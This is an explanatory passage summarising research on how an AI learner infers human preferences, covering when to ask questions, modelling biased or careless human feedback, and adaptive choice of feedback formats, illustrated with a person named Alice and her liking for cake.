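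The algorithm also decides when a question is worth asking. On 20 simulated recommendation tasks, it earned more than methods that asked questions for a fixed period and then stopped. In a simulated vaccine trial, the "teachers" were tests for COVID-19. A method that never paid for a test earned slightly more on average than the algorithm, but it never found out which vaccine was best. Whether a question is worth asking depends partly on how long the observer will use the answer.

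Biases can also reveal what a person values. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, give the example of a driver behind a slower car. A rational driver merges and stays in lane whether or not they care about speed. A short-sighted driver who cares about speed starts to overtake on the wrong side, so only the short-sighted driver's behavior reveals the preference. Chan and colleagues also compared rationality with eight kinds of irrationality in randomly generated decision problems. With enough data and a learner that modeled the irrationality correctly, seven of the eight kinds allowed better inference than rationality did, at some strength.

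When the learner treated a biased person as just noisy, it could do worse than if it had ignored the behavior and kept its initial beliefs. This risk is serious when sources conflict, because the conflict is a sign that some observation model is wrong. Getting the kind of bias right was often enough, even if its strength was somewhat off. So the observer can learn from Alice's choices without a perfect model of her weakness for cake, as long as it knows that temptation is what biases them.

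The finding about noisy teachers depends on a similar condition. *Residual Reward Models* distinguishes people who are unsure only about close comparisons from people who make mistakes on easy and hard comparisons alike. Someone who answers carelessly one time in ten picks the better option 90% of the time, however much better it is, so their error rate doesn't show how far apart the options are. An observer who mistook carelessness for uncertainty would conclude that every pair of options differed by the same amount.

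The observer can also choose what kind of feedback to request. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) describes a robot that learns to avoid side effects such as breaking vases. The robot groups similar situations and asks more often about groups where recent answers showed its predictions were wrong. It then picks a format, such as approval, correction or demonstration, based on how much it would learn, how likely the person is to respond and how much effort a response takes.

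In the study's simulations, the best order of formats depended on the task. When the robot was pushing boxes, demonstrations followed by corrections worked better with few questions, but the reverse order worked better in the vase task. The simulated people always gave accurate feedback, so the study doesn't show how the robot would handle conflicting answers. An observer could still apply the same idea to Alice by asking most about the dishes her sources disagree on.

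All these methods for choosing questions assume that the answers come from one reward function. If Alice keeps giving conflicting answers after the observer has changed the audience, the stakes, the wording and the day, she may care about both health and pleasure. Asking again which she really wants would then be pointless. The observer could instead ask how many slices of cake a month she would be content with.
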